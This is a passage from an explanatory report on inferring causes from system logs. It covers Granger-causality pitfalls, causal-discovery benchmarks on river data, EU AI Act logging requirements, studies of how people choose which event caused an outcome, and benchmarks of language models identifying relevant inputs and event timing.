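Averaging can make a one-way influence look like feedback. Suppose the number of active servers follows a website's load with a one-minute delay, and the log stores two-minute averages. An average load of 0.5 might mean that load was high in the first minute or in the second. If it was high in the first, the servers responded within the same interval, so their average is higher. If it was high in the second, the servers respond in the next interval, and load is more likely to still be high then because it tends to persist. The servers' average therefore helps to forecast the next interval's load, as if the servers were causing visits.

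A system can thus be free of cycles at one time scale and appear to have them at another. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) left this problem out of its large test of discovery methods, partly because it is hard to say what the correct graph would be.

### Updates, feedback and exact rules

A model update can change the mechanism partway through a log. Suppose that before an update, a failed search raises the chance that an assistant refuses a request from 10% to 70%, and that after the update it makes no difference. An analyst who pools equal numbers of cases from before and after would estimate an increase of 30 percentage points, which is wrong for both versions. Splitting the log at the update solves this, if someone recorded the model version.

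When a system responds to feedback by a fixed rule, its logs can fail to show whether its actions had any effect. Suppose a climate controller measures how far a room is from its target temperature and always applies a correction in proportion to that difference. In one building, 90% of any deviation would remain after a minute without the controller, and the correction reduces that to 50%. In another building, the equipment is broken and has no effect, but half of any deviation disappears by itself in a minute. Both buildings produce the same logs, so only occasions when the controller departed from its rule would show whether the equipment works.

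Granger causality also assumes some randomness, and many software components have little or none. Butler and colleagues give an example in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X:

X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) (1 − X(t−1)),

Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) (1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1)).

If X starts at 0.5 and Y at 0.4, the next Y is 0.74. Anyone who knows the equations can work backwards from 0.4 and 0.74 to find that X was 0.5, and then calculate every later value of both signals. Y's past is enough to forecast Y perfectly, so adding X can't improve the forecast, and Granger's test fails to detect that X causes Y.

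Butler and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which an analyst may conclude that Y causes X because Y's past also predicts X. This error requires an imperfect model or imperfect measurements, because with perfect ones X's own past would already predict X perfectly. In a method called convergent cross mapping, being able to reconstruct X's values from Y's history instead counts as evidence that X drives Y. But the method is sensitive to noise, and it tends to indicate influence in both directions when X drives Y very strongly.

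### How well do discovery methods perform?

Researchers can score these methods only where they already know the right graph. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) used rivers in *CausalRivers* because water upstream affects water downstream and not the reverse. Their data cover five years of flow measurements taken every 15 minutes at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They gave each method small groups of stations and scored how well it ranked real links above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

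| Method, with five stations | Random groups | Stations in a single chain | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger causality | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Link each station to the next larger river | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

VARLiNGAM is a linear method that can also find links within a single time step. For the last column, the researchers chose places where a river splits and removed the station above the split. Linear Granger causality scored lower on these groups than on the random ones, though the two kinds of group also differ in other ways.

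The last row shows a baseline that uses only the average flow at each station and the fact that rivers usually grow as they run downstream. It tied with the best discovery method on chains of five stations and beat all of them on chains of three, scoring 0.81 against 0.79 for linear Granger causality.

Even these scores are probably higher than the methods would achieve in practice, because the researchers reported results from each method's best settings, which they could identify only by knowing the answer. Rivers are also difficult in ways that matter for AI systems. Rain falls on many stations at once, and the delay between two stations keeps changing because water travels faster when the river is high.

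*TCD-Arena* tested ten methods of inferring causal links from time series, using about 30 million runs on simulated data that violated 33 assumptions to varying degrees. Its error score is the number of wrong and missing links divided by the number of real links, and a link counts as correct only if its delay is exactly right. Lower is better, and a graph with no links would score 1. VARLiNGAM had the lowest average error of any single method, 0.41, and a weighted combination of methods reached 0.36. PCMCI averaged 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.58 from correlating each signal with earlier values of the others. These averages include violations severe enough to make the simple correlation method fail, so they aren't estimates of the error on a typical log.

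In the same tests, VARLiNGAM's error rose from 0.41 to 0.78 when the analyst's maximum lag was shorter than the real delays, but only to 0.43 when it was longer than necessary. An investigator who doesn't know how long an effect takes should therefore err toward a longer maximum lag.

Which method performs best depends on the test. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods in more than 110,000 runs, under eight kinds of violation of the methods' assumptions. No method was best throughout, but those based on neural networks usually came first. In the main river tests, however, the two neural methods showed no advantage over linear ones. None of the 11 is designed to handle hidden common causes, and Yi and colleagues warn against treating a single recovered graph as definitive when the stakes are high.

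None of these three benchmarks uses logs from a deployed AI system, which may have far more unrecorded state than the river data leaves out. They also test whether a method finds general causal links, not whether it can explain particular events. *Composable Causality* (2026) notes that no earlier time-series benchmark includes the true counterfactuals. A method could therefore find every causal link without being tested on what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different.

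### What an investigator can still conclude

Logs can support some conclusions without a discovery method. Reliable timestamps rule out events that came after the decision, and an engineer who knows the system's minimum delays can also rule out events that came before the decision but too late to affect it. If a sensor reading takes at least three steps to reach the part of the system that makes decisions, the readings from the last two steps before a decision could not have influenced it.

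The architecture can also rule out links at any delay. If component B cannot receive component A's output, directly or through other components, the analyst can delete the arrow from A to B before looking at the data.

Known delays can rule out some hidden drivers. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) considers a case where past X helps forecast Y but past Y doesn't help forecast X. Under certain assumptions, a hidden driver can explain this only if it reaches X before it reaches Y, as Z does. In the robot example, if the engineer knows that the risk estimate always reaches the motors before it reaches the light, the estimate can't explain why the light predicts the slowing.

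A natural experiment is an unplanned change that can be analyzed as if it were an intervention. Suppose a fault holds X at zero for an hour. If X drives Y directly, as in the second system in the earlier table, the variance of Y falls from 1.25 to 0.45 during that hour, whereas if Z drives both, the variance stays at 1.25. The fault must affect X itself, not just the record of X, and its cause must not affect Y in some other way. An outage caused by overload would be poor evidence, since the overload may have changed Y too.

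A link from X to Y that appears in every installation of a system may still be misleading. If an unrecorded variable Z affects X and Y in the same way in every installation, it will produce the same misleading link in all of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) makes this point and presents a method, GRACE, that searches for links that something altered in at least one installation but fewer than half. If the system is linear and the alteration is large enough, GRACE can identify where it happened, which is evidence that the link is real.

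Without a natural experiment, an investigator can still calculate the range of effects that fit the log. Suppose an agent received a warning in 40% of its runs, and stopped in 90% of those runs and 20% of the others.

- If it had always received the warning, it would have stopped in 36% to 96% of all runs. The 36% comes from the runs in which it did receive the warning and stop, and nothing is known about the other 60%.
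- If it had never received the warning, it would have stopped in 12% to 52% of runs, by the same reasoning.

The warning's effect therefore lies between −16 and +84 percentage points. A range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it can rule out extreme claims but can't show that the warning had any effect.

Logs can show much more if a network fault decided at random which runs received the warning, because the two groups of runs are then comparable. The average effect of the warning is 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points. Of every 100 runs with the warning, 90 stopped and 10 did not, and about 20 would have stopped without it. At most 10 of those 20 can be among the runs that did not stop, so between 10 and 20 of the 90 would have stopped either way. The warning was therefore a but-for cause of 70 to 80 of the 90 stops, or 78% to 89%, although the log doesn't show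 which ones.

### What European law requires of logs

How much an investigator can conclude from logs depends on what someone chose to record. In the European Union, the AI Act will set minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Under *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation.

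These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 August 2028.

Article 12 doesn't mention causes. An engineering guide, *Record-Keeping*, interprets the part about risks as including identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and recommends logging each use of the model to do this. Such a log may show which inputs came before the behaviour but not which of them caused it, as in the hidden-driver example. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require providers to record a system's internal state or its random numbers, or to keep old versions available for reruns.

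The EU AI Act sets specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs that didn't lead to a match, so someone investigating a false match would have no unmatched faces to compare it with unless the provider had recorded more than the law requires.

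Logs can also omit people's decisions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. Suppose a loan officer has already decided to reject an applicant, asks an AI system a leading question and then records the rejection. In the log, the system's negative answer comes before the rejection and predicts it, but the officer's unrecorded decision led to both.

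## Which event in a sequence do people and language models name as the cause?

A run that ends in failure usually has many causes, and an explanation includes only a few of them. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which Mary spills petrol at a petrol station, John drops a cigarette, and Mary's car explodes. Both acts are but-for causes, but someone asked who caused the explosion may name only one person. The order of events and whether somebody broke a rule both influence that choice.

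### The first event or the last?

When an outcome requires several independent events, people tend to name the last one as the cause. For example, they are more likely to credit a basketball win to the last basket than to the first. When any one of the events would have been enough, they tend to name the earliest. Henne and others found both patterns in 2021 in five experiments with 5,507 people. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, builds on that work. If people judged the alarm monitor the same way, they would blame the minute-3 reading, because the alarm needs two high readings in a row. If one high reading were enough, they would blame the first high reading.

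Reuter and colleagues describe older research on a different kind of sequence, in which each event triggers the next, as with falling dominoes. People tend to name the first event in such a chain as the cause. A language-model agent's run is often closer to this kind of sequence, since each step responds to the ones before it.

The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed that people choose the event that raises the probability of the outcome the most. Suppose someone wins a prize if two coins both land heads. The first head raises the chance of winning from 25% to 50%, and the second raises it from 50% to 100%, so people should name the second as the cause. If one head is enough, the first raises the chance from 75% to 100% and the second adds nothing, so they should name the first. In a row of dominoes, the first push makes it nearly certain that the rest will fall. The study of coding agents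 that looked for the largest drop in a run's chance of success used much the same measure.

Quillien and colleagues instead propose that people imagine many versions of what happened, changing recent events more often than earlier ones. In their model, people rate an event as a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across these versions. The correlation is 1 if the event and the outcome always both happen or both don't, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier of two events happens in 90% of the imagined versions and the later one in 50%.

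| The outcome requires | Rating of the earlier event | Rating of the later event |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Either event | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The earlier event nearly always happens. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the later event if both are needed, but the later event seldom changes the outcome if either is enough.

Spellman's theory predicts the same choices here, but the 2021 experiments give some reason to prefer the explanation based on imagination. The pattern became weaker when the researchers asked people to imagine the earlier event going differently, and stronger when they asked about the later event.

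### When someone breaks a rule

Reuter and colleagues tested whom people name as the cause when the order of events suggests one person and the rules suggest another. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once, though nobody knows this. Each of 1,283 people read one of 18 versions and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the email, or answered "not sure".

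When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same time, 81.5% of people chose both. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 44% chose only the later person, which shows a preference for the last event, but about 40% still chose both.

In other versions, a company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning. When Zoe broke the policy by logging in first and Alice logged in later, 62.7% chose Zoe alone as the cause and 14.7% chose Alice alone. Without the policy, 47.7% had chosen Alice when she logged in second. Order may still have had some influence, since 80.4% chose Zoe when she broke the policy by logging in at the same time as Alice. But the difference between 80.4% and 62.7% narrowly missed the study's corrected threshold for significance.

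The researchers treat the policy as unrelated to the email because its purpose was to keep someone on the phones. But if Zoe had followed it, the two would not have been logged in together that morning. People may therefore have had a better reason for choosing Zoe as the cause than the researchers assume.

A bad outcome made people less willing to name either person as the cause. In one version, nobody had broken a rule, and the double log-in deleted important customer emails. There, 43.2% of people chose neither person, compared with 11.1% when the result was an empty email. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people may not hold someone responsible for harm that was just bad luck.

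### When one event blocks a blocker

Some events contribute to an outcome only by removing an obstacle. Thanawala and Erb studied such cases in *Revisiting causal pluralism* (2024). In their story, Anna puts a package without the required label on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would stop it, but Clara unplugs the scanner and the package arrives.

The package would not have arrived without both Anna and Clara, but in most stories of this kind, people name the person in Anna's position as the cause, not the person in Clara's. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people have two concepts of causation, one of producing an outcome and one of making a difference to it.

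Thanawala and Erb found that the order of events can reverse whom people judge to be more of a cause. The table shows whom their participants rated higher, alongside ratings calculated from Quillien and colleagues' median estimates for their model. In those estimates, people keep the first event as it happened 92% of the time, the second 71% and the third 17%. Otherwise they imagine the event afresh, with a probability of 0.87 that Anna acts, 0.09 that Brad does and 0.68 that Clara does.

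| Order of actions | Participants favoured | Model's rating of Anna | Model's rating of Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | Clara | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | Clara | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Brad, Clara, Anna | Anna | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | Anna | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The last row is the most informative because participants favoured Anna even though Clara acted later, which a simple preference for recent events would not predict. According to the model, people often imagine Brad not turning on the scanner, because he acted last. In those imagined versions, the package arrives whatever Clara does.

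Thanawala and Erb consider their results evidence against counterfactual theories. Nearly all participants knew that the package would not have arrived without Anna, even when they gave her a low rating. Quillien and colleagues reply that this counts only against simple theories based on the but-for test. In their model, a necessary event can get a low rating if people also imagine many cases in which it happens but the outcome doesn't. When Clara acts last, for example, people often imagine Anna sending the package and the scanner stopping it.

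The evidence for the model is still limited. Its predictions correlate at 0.88 with eight average ratings, but a rival model in which people favour recent events reaches 0.81. The two models differ by only about one and a half standard errors after adjusting for their complexity. Quillien and colleagues also used the same ratings that the model is meant to explain to estimate how people imagine the events.

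Thanawala and Erb suggest another possibility, that people may not see the scanner as a threat if Clara unplugs it before the package is on the belt. Quillien and colleagues think this is close to their own view and worth testing.

### Naming a cause and choosing a repair

The event people naturally name as the cause may be a poor guide to what needs fixing. The refund agent from an earlier section fails only when it opens an outdated policy and then misses the problem, which happens in 14% of runs. Since a failure requires both mistakes, people may well blame the later one. But halving the rate of either mistake would halve the failure rate to 7%, so the developer should work on whichever is easier to fix, regardless of which comes first.

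Naming only the first event as the cause can mislead when either of two mistakes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer and later posts the same file in a public folder. If people name the email as the cause of the leak and a developer prevents only the email, the public post will still leak the file.

In Reuter and colleagues' story about the deleted emails, the obvious fix is to change the software so that it doesn't delete anything when two people log in, but that was not among the answers people could choose. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs a different explanation of the same run than a listener who wants to know whom to blame.

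All these experiments used short stories, mostly about people, so they don't show how strongly users of AI tools have the same habits. Still, an explanation meant to help someone fix a system is safer if it lists every but-for cause the investigator has found, along with what would have happened without it. Showing the reader a counterfactual run without the earlier event might also help, since imagining that event differently changed people's judgements in the 2021 experiments.

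### Turning a causal model into sentences

A program that explains a run in words must choose which causes to name. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (2021) describes a small set of rules for this choice, and *Causal Explanations Over Time* extends them to models with time steps. A program that uses these rules needs a causal graph that shows whether each cause raises or lowers its effect. It answers questions about why a value is above or below a reference, such as the population average.

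To choose its wording, the program checks each direct cause of the value it is explaining. It writes "because" if the cause pushed the value in the direction it went, and "despite" if the cause pushed the other way. It then repeats the check on the causes of each cause, which produces a tree that reaches further back in time.

The main example is Hans, an invented patient whose health is below average. In the model, older age lowers health but improves nutrition, and good nutrition raises health. Health and nutrition each depend partly on their values the year before.

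| Value to explain | Direct cause | Does a higher value of the cause raise or lower it? | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low health this year | Low health last year | Raises | Because |
| Low health this year | High age this year | Lowers | Because |
| Low health this year | Good nutrition this year | Raises | Despite |
| Good nutrition this year | Good nutrition last year | Raises | Because |
| Good nutrition this year | High age this year | Raises | Because |
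| Good nutrition last year | High age last year | Raises | Because |
| Good nutrition last year | Poor nutrition two years ago | Raises | Despite |

Last year's health had the same pattern of causes as this year's, so the program merges the two years into one sentence. It reports that Hans's health has been below average for two years, mostly because it was already low a year earlier and because of his age, despite good nutrition. The pattern of causes for nutrition changed, so the program gives each year its own sentence.

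Before using "because", the program checks only whether the cause was unusually high or low and whether it raises or lowers the outcome. This is a weaker sense of "because" than in Halpern's definition, since the program doesn't compute what would have happened without the cause. If everyone in the population were as old as Hans, the explanation would omit age, even though age would be lowering Hans's health just as much.

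The method also assumes that effects are linear. It could explain why the alarm monitor's state was high, but it couldn't represent the threshold that sets off the alarm or a backup such as Billy's rock.

Trees with many variables and time steps soon become too large to read, so the user can limit their depth or keep only the strongest causes. Either choice may also leave the best place for a repair out of the explanation. For example, Hans can change his nutrition but not his age, however strong the effect of age is.

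The method can also explain an action by its likely effects. The researchers recorded 500 rounds of a simple video game in which a character scores points by collecting a power-up and then colliding with an enemy. Part of the explanation for heading towards the enemy is that this makes a collision more likely. The researchers used Granger causality and other methods to learn the game's causal graphs from the recordings, so a false link in a graph would lead to a false causal claim in an explanation.

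In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) develop this approach into a formal theory for models with and without time. They argue that language models routinely produce fluent explanations that don't reflect how the data arose, and that a program should instead derive explanations from the causal model. Their rules distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, and causes that raise a value from those that lower it.

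They also ran a user study to compare the resulting explanations with people's causal judgements in everyday situations. Such a comparison can show whether the explanations seem natural, but not whether they name the right thing to repair, because people's judgements vary with the order of events and with who broke a rule.

### Can language models tell which inputs mattered?

As an earlier section described, language models that judge agents' transcripts often name the wrong step, possibly because they lack information about how the agent and its tools work. *TempoBench* removes this difficulty by giving the model a complete description of a small machine and a record of one run. In the first task, the model gives the output and next state at every step of the run. In the second, it identifies which inputs at each step were necessary for a particular output. The correct answers come from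 formal methods for finding causes in a recorded run.

One example is a bot that handles proposed changes to a program. On day 1, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, and both inputs affect the bot's decision to move the change on to review. On day 2, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input affects what the bot does, because the review stage has only one possible next step. The failed test still looks important in a log.

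The table shows the results on 1,500 problems. The second column covers only the steps where at least one input mattered. The last two columns show the share of a model's listed inputs that were correct and the share of all correct inputs that it listed.

| Model | Steps followed correctly | Steps with the right causes | Listed inputs that were correct | Correct inputs that were listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
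| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 32.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 24.6% | 47.9% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 24.4% | 48.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 77.8% | 24.8% | 66.1% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0% | 32.1% | 65.4% | 62.3% |

Haiku and the non-reasoning DeepSeek models found nearly all the inputs that mattered but listed about as many that didn't. Extra inputs accounted for over 94% of the non-reasoning models' mistakes and 75% to 84% of the reasoning models'. A developer who followed such an explanation would investigate several harmless events along with the real causes.

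The gap between R1's 96% and 32%, which the paper emphasises, depends on which steps are counted. Over all steps, including those at which no input mattered, R1 identified the causes correctly 69.8% of the time. The reasoning version of V3.2 reached 79.2%, slightly better than its score for following the run. Haiku and the two non-reasoning DeepSeek models scored below 7%, because they usually listed inputs even when none had mattered. Extended reasoning seems to have helped most with recognising that an event was irrelevant.

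None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. The scores are lower bounds because answers in the wrong format counted as incorrect.

Training on such problems helps small models, but it is less clear how far the skill carries over. After training on *TempoBench* problems and general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score at naming the causes rose from 0% to 15.2%. The paper also reports a gain of 19.6 points on another benchmark's questions about natural indirect effects, the part of an effect that passes through later events. But training on *TempoBench* alone raised the model's overall score on that benchmark from 32.5% to 49.5%, while training on ordinary mathematics problems raised it to 52.9%.

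### Do language models use the times of events?

Before a model names an event as a cause, it should check that the event came before the effect. *Put the World Back* tests whether language models use timestamps when they reason about events and measurements. One task has 150 questions, each of which gives the model the events of a basketball game in order, with one missing, and a table of scores with the gap marked. The model has to choose the missing event from four options.

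The other task has 160 questions. In each one, the model is given several news summaries in random order, a separate list of times, and a series of scores for how hostile or cooperative each event was. It has to choose the correct order from four options. The researchers then changed the times and measured the share of correct answers.

| Times the model receives | Basketball, Sonnet-5 | Basketball, GLM-5.3-Flash | News, GLM-5.3-Flash |
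|---|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 98.0% | 97.3% | 52% |
| Only the intervals between events | 96.7% | 98.7% | 40% |
| None | 94.7% | 94.7% | 12% |
| Times attached to the wrong events | 88.7% | 86.7% | 32% |

In the basketball task, the models hardly needed the times because the order of events and the marked gap were enough. A larger Qwen model gave similar results, but a smaller one fell from 68.0% to 51.3% without times. In the news task, GLM-5.3-Flash needed the times. Its score of 12% is below the 25% expected from guessing because in many runs it never chose an option.

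Even there, the model often used the dates to recall world events. When it had only the intervals, it more often matched the tone of each story to the hostility scores. Sonnet-5 still got 43% of the news questions right without any times, probably because it had memorized the events.

The models seldom detected incorrect times. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in about 1% of its basketball runs and about a third of its news runs. Neither task required naming a cause, so these results don't measure how often a model would name an event that happened too late to be the cause. But they suggest that a correct-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model checked the dates, so checking them with a separate program is safer.
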